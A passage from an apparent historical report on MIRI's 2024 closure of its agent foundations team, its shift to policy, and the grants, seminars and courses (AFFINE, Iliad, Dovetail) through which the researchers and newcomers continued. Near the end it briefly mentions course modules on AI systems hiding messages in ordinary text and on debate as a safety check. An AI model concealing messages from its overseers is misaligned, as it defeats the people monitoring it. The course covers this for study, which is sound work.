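In another footnote to the update, MIRI's research manager disagrees with the decision to rank research below policy and communications. The footnote is signed only "Lisa", but the update's acknowledgements thank Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had introduced in that role three months earlier.

Thiergart agreed that a push for effective regulation could help in the short term, but she thought that in the longer term research was MIRI's comparative advantage and should remain a substantial focus. She expected little regulatory success in the next one to three years, and put more hope in persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a consensus among researchers about the risks. For those audiences, and for the scientists who advise governments, she thought MIRI needed technical arguments, ideally with empirical support, more than philosophical arguments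 addressed to the public.

Thiergart's footnote offered only partial support for continuing long-term theoretical research such as work on tiling agents. She wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and the metrics behind them. She gave agent foundations a supporting role, suggesting that MIRI could draw on its experience in the field to produce theoretical frameworks for this work.

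MIRI soon adopted part of her proposal. In October 2023 a staff member had thought MIRI was unlikely to create a policy division, because American law limits how much a charity of its type may spend on lobbying, including staff time. By April 2024, according to Stewart, MIRI was launching a technical governance team to research how limits on AI development could be designed, monitored and enforced. The team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett and aimed to have five to eight members by the end of the year. MIRI's *Our Team* still listed Thiergart as research manager in December 2024. However, MIRI did not keep research as a whole at the level she wanted.

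### The June 2024 announcement

On 29 May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, whose stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In it, MIRI also ranked policy, communications and technical governance research above technical alignment research. The January update had not separated the two kinds of research.

In its newsletter the following month, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of June and that its members would continue as independent researchers. The announcement appeared between an item on why the United States should not race to build superintelligence and another on comments that the governance team had sent to a federal agency.

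MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, the two had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, and they had moved on to other priorities. The word "sponsored" makes most sense in light of the separate research budgets of 2023. MIRI did not say whether the theorists' salaries came out of Soares's and Yudkowsky's budgets. Either way, a team that depended on two senior people's confidence would have been in a weak position once they lost it. Bourgon also had a research budget and evidently did not use it to keep the team.

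The senior leaders considered at least two alternatives. One was to give the team a new focus. Thiergart had sketched a similar idea in a footnote in January, though the announcement does not connect the two. A new focus would have kept the theorists employed but might have effectively ended their research, since skill in provability logic does not transfer easily to work such as monitoring computer chips. The announcement does not record whether the theorists would have agreed.

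The other alternative was fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives money and handles administration for a group that is not itself a charity. The team would have become independent, and MIRI would have held donations restricted to the team's work. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. From outside, sponsorship looks attractive because it would have spared the theorists from finding a new legal home, and donors who valued the research could have funded it directly even if MIRI's leaders did not believe in it.

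MIRI explained its choice in one sentence, writing that its leaders ultimately decided that parting ways "made the most sense". Several reasons are possible, though all are guesswork. Administering a team takes staff time even when the money comes from elsewhere, and MIRI was then building two new teams. Its leaders may have worried that a theory group under MIRI's name would muddle MIRI's message to governments that nobody would solve alignment in time. Or the theorists may have preferred to separate completely. The loss of the team's sponsors is the best-documented part of the decision, while the choice of a full separation over a looser tie remains largely unexplained.

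MIRI otherwise wrote warmly about the team in the announcement, praising its "stellar work" and calling its research a real attempt at one of the most important challenges facing humanity.

### Was the reason money?

Lack of money probably does not explain why MIRI closed the team. In December 2024 MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves, more than it had typically held during past fundraisers, and dropped its plan to hold a fundraiser that year. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and finish the year with $16 million, enough for nearly three years at that rate. The two-year estimate assumed growth, and MIRI expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025 as it added communications and governance staff. That increase alone, roughly $0.9 million to $1.4 million, would probably have paid for several theorists.

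The outlook was somewhat worse when the leaders made their decision. Earlier in 2024 they had expected the reserves to fall below two years of spending, the minimum that MIRI tries to hold. A good year on the stock market and lower costs than expected helped to prevent this. Some of the saving may have come from the theorists' departure halfway through the year, in which case the December figures make the position in June look slightly better than it was. But an organisation that expects to hold slightly less than two years of spending is not short of money in any ordinary sense. In its May strategy, MIRI named staffing as the main constraint on its communications work.

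The new strategy also put some of MIRI's income at risk. MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would pay for campaigning, though it thought the new message might be easier to fund than the old research. If cost had been the main concern, fiscal sponsorship would have been a natural solution, because the team's own donors would have covered its salaries. MIRI closed the team because its leaders wanted to spend their money and attention on other work.

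### Had MIRI stopped believing in dangerous agents?

Another explanation is that MIRI gave up the account of AI risk behind the theorists' work. On that account, the danger comes from a powerful system that pursues its own goals, so it seemed worth studying agents in the abstract. By 2024 the leading AI systems were language models, which learned from human writing and usually did roughly what their users asked. Critics of MIRI argued that such systems had little in common with the agents it had warned about, and one might naturally suppose that MIRI had quietly come to agree.

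MIRI's later publications rule out the idea that it had changed its mind about agents. Early in 2024 Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, both then at MIRI, published a report arguing that training powerful AI would lead by default to misalignment and catastrophe unless researchers made fundamental advances. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarises its claim about superintelligence made with anything like current techniques. They treated deep learning as a reason for more concern, because developers who train a system have less control over what it ends up pursuing than they would if they had designed it piece by piece. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, complained that the technology had changed completely since 2008 but the core of MIRI's story had not changed at all. Her complaint is further evidence that MIRI had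 not changed its mind.

Soares and Yudkowsky had lost confidence that the research would avert the danger. They still thought humanity needed to understand goal-directed systems much better, but they no longer expected people of ordinary ability to manage it in time. A prospective theorist can therefore accept everything they wrote about the danger and still reject their reason for closing the team, by being more optimistic about how much time is left or about what a small group of mathematicians can do.

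### What MIRI did next

MIRI's Technical Governance Team began by commenting on other people's proposals. In mid-2024 it responded to draft documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and to a framework for AI risk by four senators, including Mitt Romney. In November 2025 it published a proposal of its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. The treaty is built around limits on the scale of AI training and restrictions on certain kinds of research. The team published its reasoning for where to set the limits.

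In May 2024, the communications staff planned to produce a short book for general readers and a detailed accompanying online reference. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a *New York Times* bestseller, and its online supplement served as the reference. The title phrase had already appeared in the newsletter that announced the theorists' departure, in an item about racing to superintelligence. MIRI reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI considered it too early to judge the overall effect.

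In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left, $6 million less than a year earlier. Its central estimate for its 2026 budget was $8 million, possibly rising to $10 million or more if it grew quickly, so it needed $16 million for two years of reserves. It therefore aimed to raise $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with a more ambitious target of $10 million. So MIRI's finances were tighter eighteen months after the theorists left than when they left, mainly because of the work that had taken priority over theirs.

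By the middle of 2026 MIRI resembled a campaigning organisation with a policy research group attached. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, introduced a daily news and commentary service called AI StopWatch. It also reported an article in *The Hill* in favour of a global halt, six governance papers for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and "generous donations" that would allow bolder plans. It mentioned no work on agent foundations, and neither did the latest items on MIRI's updates page in the autumn, which included a memo on China's statements about AI governance, a giveaway of 1,000 copies of the book, and a newsletter welcoming calls from AI executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, on MIRI's behalf, a statement by the governance researcher Aaron Scher that the policy world had only recently learned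 of the danger of superintelligence.

MIRI had started to train newcomers again, but in governance. Its governance researchers supervised junior colleagues through outside programmes, and *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI* announces a research fellowship for 2026, with between 5 and 20 places depending on the strength of the applicants. Twenty fellows would be more than twice the nine interns MIRI took in 2018. The institute evidently still had the will and the capacity to teach, and now trained people for the work it was hiring for.

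MIRI still did a little alignment research. In late 2024 its communications team said there was "much less than before", and a year later its fundraising appeal still referred to a "small amount" of in-house technical alignment research. In May 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under the title "Research", separately from the governance researchers. Both had worked on agent foundations in MIRI's earlier years.

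Their listing does not show what they were working on. MIRI's short biography of Sam Eisenstat, still online in August 2026, lists logical uncertainty as his current subject, but it reads like an introduction to a new employee and may date from around 2017, when he joined. Of its staff of about 26, MIRI still employed at most two people with a background in agent foundations, and it had no programme through which newcomers could learn from them.

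## What did the team's researchers do between mid-2024 and mid-2026?

The former team members whose work is public kept working on the same problems, but most had to find their own grants and donations. In 2024, supporters tried to build a new organisation around them but raised little money. Several of them had the same employer again only in 2026, when they joined Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research.

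It is not entirely clear who lost a job in June 2024. MIRI named only Scott Garrabrant, adding "and others", and Abram Demski confirmed in August that he was one of them. It is less clear whether Sam Eisenstat was. Later that year he was raising money for his own project, but MIRI was one of two charities that could receive it for him, and MIRI still listed him as a researcher in May 2026. Jeremy Gillen worked at MIRI early in 2024, but may not have belonged to the team.

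There is little public record of what Garrabrant did in these two years before Gillen named him as a member of Resolution's new team. Demski wrote far more openly about his circumstances than the others did, so his is the only case known in much detail, and it may not be typical.

### Demski's first months outside MIRI

On 8 August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not secured a grant. Dealing with MIRI's decision process about the closure, and later applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of the first half of the year and left him less time for research. For the sake of his sanity, he now meant to stop worrying about money for a while and think about the research.

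He also set up a page on Patreon, a site for monthly donations. He didn't expect it to become his main income, though he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. His highest tier was at first $50 a month, and readers told him he was asking for too little. Someone soon signed up for $500 a month, and one reader proposed a $10,000 tier, which would pay a full researcher's salary.

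Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work. He planned to keep working on tiling agents, do broader work on confused concepts such as human values, and perhaps explore using AI to speed up safety research.

Demski did want to work more openly. He accepted that some research should stay private, but his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on secrecy. There had always been an idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he had never been clear what. He also thought that secret research was much slower because it lacked feedback. Soares had argued nearly the opposite in 2018, and both views rest on impressions from inside the institute.

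Secrecy had left research on tiling in a fragile state. In *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024), a call for trainees that autumn, Demski mentioned many unpublished results and ideas. Of the people who had worked on tiling, he knew of no one else who was still doing so.

### Living on individual grants

A salaried researcher can start a problem that may take five years, but an independent one raises money for a fixed period, usually a year or so, and has no salary if the next grant comes late. Demski was still looking for funding when he issued the autumn call and did not get his money for 2025 until that year had begun, so he apparently went several months without a grant. He also secured funding for 2026 during 2025. In January 2026 he opened an appeal for 2027, as he reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026). His financial reserves would last longer than the grants,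 which must have made the gaps easier to bear. A newcomer without savings or a reputation could not have worked this way for long.

Individuals also need an organization to receive donations for them, because American donors can deduct only gifts to charities from their taxes. For this reason, one of Demski's readers suggested Manifund, a platform for funding individual projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists MIRI and Ashgro, which handles administration for AI safety projects, as the receiving charities for Eisenstat's project. MIRI had decided against fiscal sponsorship for the whole team, but it evidently did not object to handling money for one theorist.

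The same list suggests roughly how close such a project was to being funded. Twelve people advised the donor Jaan Tallinn on a round worth about $19.9 million. For each application, they estimated how valuable further money would be at each level of funding. The fund then used the same estimates to work out how a larger budget would be divided. Eisenstat's project would have received $70,000 more if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $130,000 more if it had been $10 million larger. These amounts were suggestions to other donors, not grants. At the $10,000 a month that Demski's reader had in mind, $130,000 would pay one researcher for thirteen months. The advisers thus thought the work was worth more money, but even the $70,000 would have required a budget about a quarter larger.

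### AFFINE

The first attempt to find the researchers a new home began within weeks of MIRI's announcement. In the comments on the announcement, one supporter said they had drafted an open letter against the closure, because the research might be critical and should be ready for a time when AI systems could help with it. After talking to the team, the supporter decided not to publish the letter, reasoning that the researchers could raise their own money and set their own agenda in a separate organisation, whereas MIRI no longer had much hope for the work. The supporter was helping to arrange fiscal sponsorship and expected this to succeed for most of the researchers, though the group had not yet settled on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

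The resulting organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI members but received only relatively small amounts. Nobody has published the fund's reasons, but the lack of a common agenda may have contributed, since the fund had to judge several people with different plans. When someone later complained in the same discussion that there was "still no such new home", the reply was that the researchers would probably keep applying for money separately.

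AFFINE remained in use as an affiliation. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, describes Abram Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE in his mentor profile but as independent on another page. Both descriptions may have been accurate, since he was living on grants and donations.

AFFINE began teaching in 2026 with a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty people, most with a background in science or mathematics. *AFFINE* (2026), the organisers' retrospective, argues that most training programmes want results within months, which steers newcomers towards problems that are already clearly defined. AFFINE wanted its participants to spend the month on problems that were not yet clearly defined. They found this difficult at first because they did not believe their output would go unjudged, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly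 wanted. The organisers eventually told them not to work on anything on which they could make significant progress in a month.

The seminar had nineteen mentors, including Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Kaarel Hänni, though some stayed only briefly. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors for the usual arrangement of one mentor to a small group, so participants did most of the teaching. They used an app to list topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. A month later, participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. They had chosen to spend a month this way, so the scores are better evidence of enthusiasm than of learning. The organisers acknowledged that they could not measure the freedom of thought they hoped to encourage.

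Money was still very tight. After the seminar, AFFINE asked donors to fund two months of minimum-wage pay for its core team, Mateusz Bagiński, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer. They were planning a second seminar for January 2027 and hoped to add a longer fellowship, and eventually a hub to support several research organisations. AFFINE could bring theorists and students together, but it could hardly have offered the former MIRI researchers the salaries they had lost.

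### Trainees without an institute

Demski took on four trainees (Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov) in early 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time remote programme. He had no funding to supervise them. The commitment was ten hours a week from 11 January to 27 April, or about 150 hours. A MIRI intern in 2018 who worked a normal week for ten weeks would have spent about 400 hours on research and training, with experienced theorists in the same building.

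The trainees still benefited. Hsia and Rapoport co-authored *Understanding Trust*, and as the camp ended, Demski reported that most of the group planned to keep meeting every Thursday. The meetings were still going in January 2026, and newcomers could ask to join. Malov later helped with the AFFINE seminar. Demski also signed up to mentor at MATS in the summer of 2026, and MATS lists his time commitment as one to two hours a week.

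He could not offer any of them a job, as MIRI had sometimes done with its interns, because he lived on grants for one person. He also lacked an institute's support staff. He recorded most of the camp's meetings to publish as an introduction to his research, but he disliked listening to himself and found the editing difficult. Nearly nine months after the camp ended, two videos were online.

Demski is the only former team member with a public list of trainees from these years. Neither Garrabrant nor Eisenstat was among AFFINE's mentors.

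### Trust between agents

*Understanding Trust*, which contains three tiling theorems, appeared in March 2025. Demski had drafted it in 2024, so he may have done part of the work while MIRI still employed him. He wrote his next paper, *Communication & Trust*, for the 2025 meeting of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research. That paper is clearer evidence that he could continue his research without an employer.

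The earlier paper treats self-modification as a special class of action that always works and whose effects the agent knows. Real agents have no such class of action. A robot that climbs a ladder may fall and damage its processor, even though it wasn't trying to change its program. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation, so it has to consider whether it will still be able to carry out its plans after any action, not only after editing its code. Demski calls the new paper an incremental improvement.

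Part of the difficulty is to avoid making trust too easy. MIRI researchers had earlier developed reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets an agent reason about itself and similar agents without contradiction. But such an agent can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its successor's, so tiling results that rely on these oracles do not satisfy the Vingean principle, which Demski wants tiling results to satisfy.

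More recently he has put less effort into perfecting decision theory. His MATS project uses logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, to model two reasoners. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and the goal is to work out when the first should trust the second. This is still very abstract, but it is closer than the coin-toss puzzles to a decision AI developers face about how far to rely on their own systems' research.

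### Condensation

In 2025, Eisenstat published his theory of condensation, which concerns how a mind should divide what it knows into concepts. Condensation measures how much one has to look up to answer particular questions. Information theory usually studies compression, or how to store data in as little space as possible, but a well-compressed file often has to be unpacked in full before anyone can use any of it.

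*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only quantity to minimize is the amount of text fetched.

Suppose the answers to two questions depend on the same 10 bits of information, and each answer also needs 5 bits of its own. The numbers of bits required are as follows.

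| Arrangement | Visitor asks one question | Visitor asks both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 20 | 20 |
| One notebook per question | 15 | 30 |
| One shared notebook and two private ones | 15 | 20 |

The last arrangement is best because it puts the shared information in its own notebook. In Demski's example, notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on a third notebook about differential equations, which stands for a concept.

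In general, write *X*<sub>Q</sub> for the answers to a set of questions *Q*, and *Y*<sub>A</sub> for the notebook whose tags are the set *A*. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something. The cost of answering *Q* is

Σ H(*Y*<sub>A</sub> | all notebooks with every tag in *A* and at least one more),

summed over the notebooks with a tag in *Q*. The condition is there because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks too, so the specialised ones need not repeat them. The cost can never be less than H(*X*<sub>Q</sub>), the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect when it equals this minimum for every *Q*.

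Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same answers must approximately correspond. Two minds that organise the same material well will therefore be able to translate each other's concepts. This matters for alignment because people want to know whether an AI system has concepts they could recognise. Demski suggests applying the method to the internal activity of neural networks, or designing new systems with condensation in mind.

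The theory has serious limits. Some questions have no perfect condensation. One example is asking for the result of each of two fair coin tosses and whether they match. Any two of the three answers are independent, so no pair has common information that could go in a shared notebook. The clerk needs three private notebooks of one bit each, even though the three answers together contain only two bits, since any two determine the third. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, and it assumes that visitors ask several questions at once. In the table, one notebook per question is as good as the best arrangement for a visitor who asks only one. Demski finds this assumption hard to justify except by the results it gives.

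Eisenstat may still have been on MIRI's staff when he did this work, so it is weaker evidence than Demski's papers that theorists could manage without an employer. But the researchers did keep working together. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), came out of conversations with Eisenstat, and Gillen commented on a draft of Eisenstat's survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026). Demski says most of his hope of defining agency and corrigibility in terms that survive a change of concepts comes from condensation.

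Eisenstat acknowledges in the survey that the theory is at an early stage. In his main worked example, a set of dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two of them. Under suitable conditions, the hidden biases form a nearly perfect condensation of the observations. He wants less artificial examples, and conditions loose enough to cover them. For instance, two people can divide the same random walk into stretches at different points. Their variables will not match one to one, but a few of one person's variables nearly determine each of the other's. He would like a theorem that explains such cases, and asks anyone seriously attempting these problems to contact him.

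## Where could an aspiring theorist learn after 2024?

Few beginners could take up Eisenstat's invitation, because they would first need to learn the theory behind his open problems. When the agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024, no full-time course taught mathematics graduates that theory. For nearly two years, the main options were conferences and a few places on small mentored projects. In April 2026 Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, began running month-long courses in London, with $5,000 for each student's travel and housing. But the courses cover mathematical alignment research in general and spend only one day in twenty on agent foundations.

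### The conferences

Iliad grew out of a conference called ILIAD. Ammann (2024) announced the first ILIAD on 5 June 2024, a few weeks before the theorists left MIRI, so the organisers were probably not responding to the closure. It ran from 28 August to 3 September at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, and Iliad (2025) put attendance at about 120.

Tickets to Iliad (2024) were free, and the event offered help with travel and accommodation to people who needed it. There were five organised tracks, and participants could also propose and lead their own sessions. One track covered agent foundations. The others covered computational mechanics, which studies how systems store and process information; singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn; the use of causal models to understand agents' incentives; and how all these subjects fit together. Garrabrant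 and Kosoy were among the announced speakers.

Iliad held a second conference in August 2025, which Garrabrant also planned to attend, according to Iliad (2025). Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at its third conference, from 3 to 7 August 2026.

Five days is too short to learn a subject, but a newcomer can use a conference to find out who works on what. The organisers also began to publish proceedings, because they thought academic journals still didn't suit abstract, long-term alignment research. Iliad published nine papers from the first conference and openly acknowledged that publication took more than eight months and that reviewers, whom the organisers assigned at random, often judged work outside their expertise. For the second issue, the organisers aimed to finish reviews within two months and pay about $200 for each useful one. They also expected to mentor authors a little if submissions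 stayed at around 25. Submitting a paper might help an unknown author more than attending the conference, since detailed criticism from an expert is hard to get on a forum.

A smaller series at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh covers only agent foundations. Iliad organised the third conference, from 2 to 6 March 2026, for about 35 people. The listed programme included decision theory, logical induction, causality, and bounded optimality (the best an agent can do with limited computing power). Commenting on the announcement, a local student wondered whether someone still at university would have anything to contribute. A meeting of this size mostly helps people who already have a problem to discuss, so the doubt is understandable. In that respect, the conference is more like MIRI's 2013 research workshops than its summer fellows programme.

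### From a research residency to a taught course

Iliad began training researchers through a pilot residency with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety and is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). The residency was for people who had, or were working towards, a doctorate or equivalent research experience. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025), residents would spend six weeks developing a research proposal with an established mentor, in London or remotely, and would receive between $6,000 and $15,000, depending on seniority. PIBBSS and Iliad (2025) wanted residents to then win philanthropic funding for new research groups or other projects. The residency suited experienced mathematicians who wanted to change fields, but not recent graduates.

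In early 2026 Iliad split the residency into two programmes. The Iliad Intensive teaches the subject, and the Iliad Fellowship offers three months of mentored research.

The first Intensive ran in April 2026. According to Iliad, students met five days a week for four weeks, with about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or some 130 hours in total. They listened to lectures, read papers, discussed them, solved mathematical exercises and wrote code. Iliad compared the course with ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for alignment research, but promised more mathematics and less coding.

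Forty people applied for the April course and 16 took part. Iliad looked mainly for mathematical ability, usually shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but the bar was not very high. One person who asked about it had taken two undergraduate courses in calculus and one in probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser replied that they would probably have got in. Iliad told another person, who had a physics degree and some proof-based courses, that their background was enough.

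Later courses were probably harder to get into. In a comment reported on a later copy of its course description, Iliad said that competition seemed to be increasing, although the number of places was also growing quickly.

### What the Iliad Intensive teaches

Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the April curriculum on 11 May as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, partly so that others could study it independently. Leon Lang is Iliad's head of curriculum development, and about 20 people contributed to the materials. Each module takes a day and lists learning outcomes, prerequisites and further reading. The five clusters of modules cover alignment, learning, interpretability, agency and the limits of safety guarantees.

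The alignment cluster introduces the problem and explains how AI companies try to solve it in practice. One day covers the theory of learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Students show that the method leads to the right objective if people choose in a particular idealised way, picking an option more often the better it is. They then consider how real people differ from this ideal, for example because they cannot judge complicated behaviour.

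Learning theory gets five days, more than any other subject. The cluster starts with three problems that any powerful learner faces: having the truth among the hypotheses it can express, telling truth from noise with limited data, and finding a good hypothesis in a practical amount of time. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones, handles the first two but gives no practical way to search. Neural networks seem to manage all three, and the rest of the cluster covers attempts to explain how.

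Singular learning theory is one candidate. Suppose, for example, that a model has one adjustable parameter *w* and makes no error at *w* = 0. If its error elsewhere is *w*², the values of *w* with an error below a small number ε form an interval of length 2ε<sup>1/2</sup>. If the error is *w*⁴, the interval has length 2ε<sup>1/4</sup>. For ε = 0.0001 these lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second model has ten times as many nearly perfect settings. The exponent, 1/2 or 1/4 here, is the local learning coefficient λ. With *n* data points, a Bayesian learner favors solutions with a low value of, roughly, *n* × error + λ log *n*, so between two that fit equally well, it favors the one with the smaller λ. In a neural network, a small λ goes with a structurally simpler solution.

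This is quite different from proving that an agent can trust its successor, because the theorist studies what training tends to produce and can test predictions on real networks. The interpretability cluster is also practical. Students learn to train networks in code, then spend a day on reverse-engineering them and another on computational mechanics, which studies what a network must represent internally to predict a random process well.

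The last day of that cluster is closer to agent foundations. It covers natural latents, variables that two minds should both arrive at when they model the same world. Such a variable must explain all the dependence between the parts of a system and be recoverable from only some of those parts. The same module includes condensation, a theory that the former MIRI theorist Eisenstat published in 2025, so a student in 2026 could learn it in class within about a year of publication. Few outsiders could learn MIRI theorists' work that soon when MIRI kept most of its results private.

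The agency cluster includes a day on reinforcement learning, where students choose between programming and proofs, and a day on AIXI and the axioms behind expected utility. Students prove, among other results, that AIXI can learn to perform well in environments where learning is possible. Another day covers world models, the internal representations that let an agent plan without acting.

Agent foundations has the remaining day. Iliad's description lists six subjects:

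- coherence arguments and the complete class theorem, which link sensible behaviour to maximising expected utility
- Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle
- tiling agents and Vingean reflection
- logical induction
- functional and updateless decision theory
- the thermodynamics of optimisation

With 6.5 hours of teaching, each topic gets little more than an hour. A good student could follow the proof of Löb's theorem in that time and see why it causes trouble for an agent that builds a successor. The student would not have time to try to repair a failed definition, which is closer to what a theorist does.

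Readers can also correct published notes, as they did with Iliad's summary of the coherence arguments. The summary starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone can lead this agent through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together waste its resources. It concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if its preferences fit a utility function. A commenter who had written against this argument before, and was surprised to see it repeated, pointed out that the example rules out circular preferences but does not show that an agent must be able to rank every pair of options. Someone replied that the objection was right, but that many real tasks supply a complete ranking anyway, since more profit, for instance, is better than less. A student working alone might have read the original paragraph and thought the matter was settled.

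The final cluster covers ways to guarantee safety and their limits. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a person only has to check small steps. Other modules cover messages that AI systems could hide in ordinary text and the difficulty of proving anything useful about a large network's worst-case behavior.

Agent foundations takes up one of the course's twenty days (5%) if only the dedicated module is counted, and four days (20%) if the days on idealised agency, world models, and abstractions and latents are included.

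In Iliad's brief published impressions of the April course, Lang and colleagues write that participants liked it overall and recommend it to others, but that the quality of teaching was uneven and not everyone agreed with the choice of topics. They give no completion rate, and they published too soon to know what the 16 students would do next. A commenter had put the materials on the reading list for the newest fellowship at Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, and reported that people there really liked them.

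### More courses and longer fellowships

After April, Iliad scheduled a second Intensive in London for June, then announced four more for August through November. The August course in Berkeley lasted three weeks and directly followed the conference. The other three last four weeks each and are in London in September, Berkeley in October and London in November. Each course comes with the same $5,000. Iliad said it would select people by estimated mathematical strength. It can write letters of invitation for foreign applicants but does not provide visas.

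The Fellowship is harder to enter. Iliad intends it mainly for people at doctoral or postdoctoral level, though it does not require a degree. Iliad told one applicant that it is hard to get in without either substantial mathematical research experience or a good performance on the Intensive. The autumn Fellowship runs in London from 7 September to 4 December 2026, with an allowance of $6,000 a month. Possible subjects include causality, abstractions, computational mechanics and the geometry of neural networks, so a fellow might not work on agent foundations. Fellows also get help applying for 6 to 24 months of further funding.

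Iliad (2026) then added three more Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December. The October cohort lasts 11 weeks and the others last 14, and fellows can choose between London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Iliad explained that little time remains before AI becomes very powerful, so people should enter the field as soon as possible. MIRI's leaders had concluded from a similar premise that they should stop employing theorists.

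### Supervision in agent foundations itself

Dovetail, led by former MIRI fellow Alex Altair, offers the closest thing to an apprenticeship in agent foundations. Altair first tried mentoring through AI Safety Camp, the part-time remote programme in which Demski later supervised four trainees. Altair's participants were unpaid and spent most of three months getting up to speed. In September 2024 he advertised paid places, funded by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on large-scale risks. *Work with me on agent foundations independent fellowship* described a role that could resemble an internship, a research assistantship or a postdoctoral post.

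Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and one member of his earlier camp project joined them. Dovetail reported the following year that he had turned some people away because their mathematics was too weak and others because it was too strong for him to help them. Fellows earned $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025 they had received about $24,000 of the $60,000 grant, or roughly 1,000 hours' pay.

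The fellows produced four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two that set out ideas not yet in mathematical form. They had written no papers because Altair thought none of their results deserved one. Preparing people for research had again taken about three months. He contrasted this with projects where someone trains a small model, runs an experiment and has something to publish within three months whatever the outcome. He therefore extended the fellowship by four months.

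Altair acknowledged that he had not produced a result in three years of research and could not keep up with four people's separate technical projects. Feedback from his groups was almost entirely positive, but his account suggests that experienced supervisors were scarce. Fellows had company, a salary and someone to talk to every week, but no mentor who had already solved a similar problem.

Dovetail grew after the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, gave it a grant. Dovetail (2025) invited applications by 15 September 2025 for a ten-week fellowship that could be extended to a year. Altair and Alfred Harwood would lead about four to six fellows, from keen undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, paid £36,000 a year pro rata. By then they estimated that learning enough agent foundations to see how the research problems fit in would take six weeks rather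 than three months, which would still leave only four weeks of the initial fellowship.

One suggested project started from a theorem that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Dovetail wanted a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result. When the cohort finished, Santiago Cifuentes offered a talk on related extensions to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see their whole environment. Dovetail had too many end-of-cohort talks to fit into one day. The longer fellowship seems to have given some people time to prove results.

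For 2026 Dovetail (2026) raised the rate to £30 an hour, or £62,400 a year, but its funding required fellows to live in the United Kingdom, start by 1 June and finish by mid-August. Any extension depended on new funding. Oxford Mathematics (2026) advertised the places in its bulletin on 22 April. Applicants needed strong mathematical research ability but no experience of AI safety. The bulletin could reach students who had never read LessWrong. In 2024 Altair had found that most of his applicants were either already attached to the LessWrong community or applying for anything related to AI.

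PrincInt's own fellowship runs for three months in London, from June to September 2026, and pays $4,000 a month plus housing support. PrincInt pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology with AI safety mentors. Most of its projects are therefore unlikely to involve agent foundations, but Vanessa Kosoy was a mentor for 2026.

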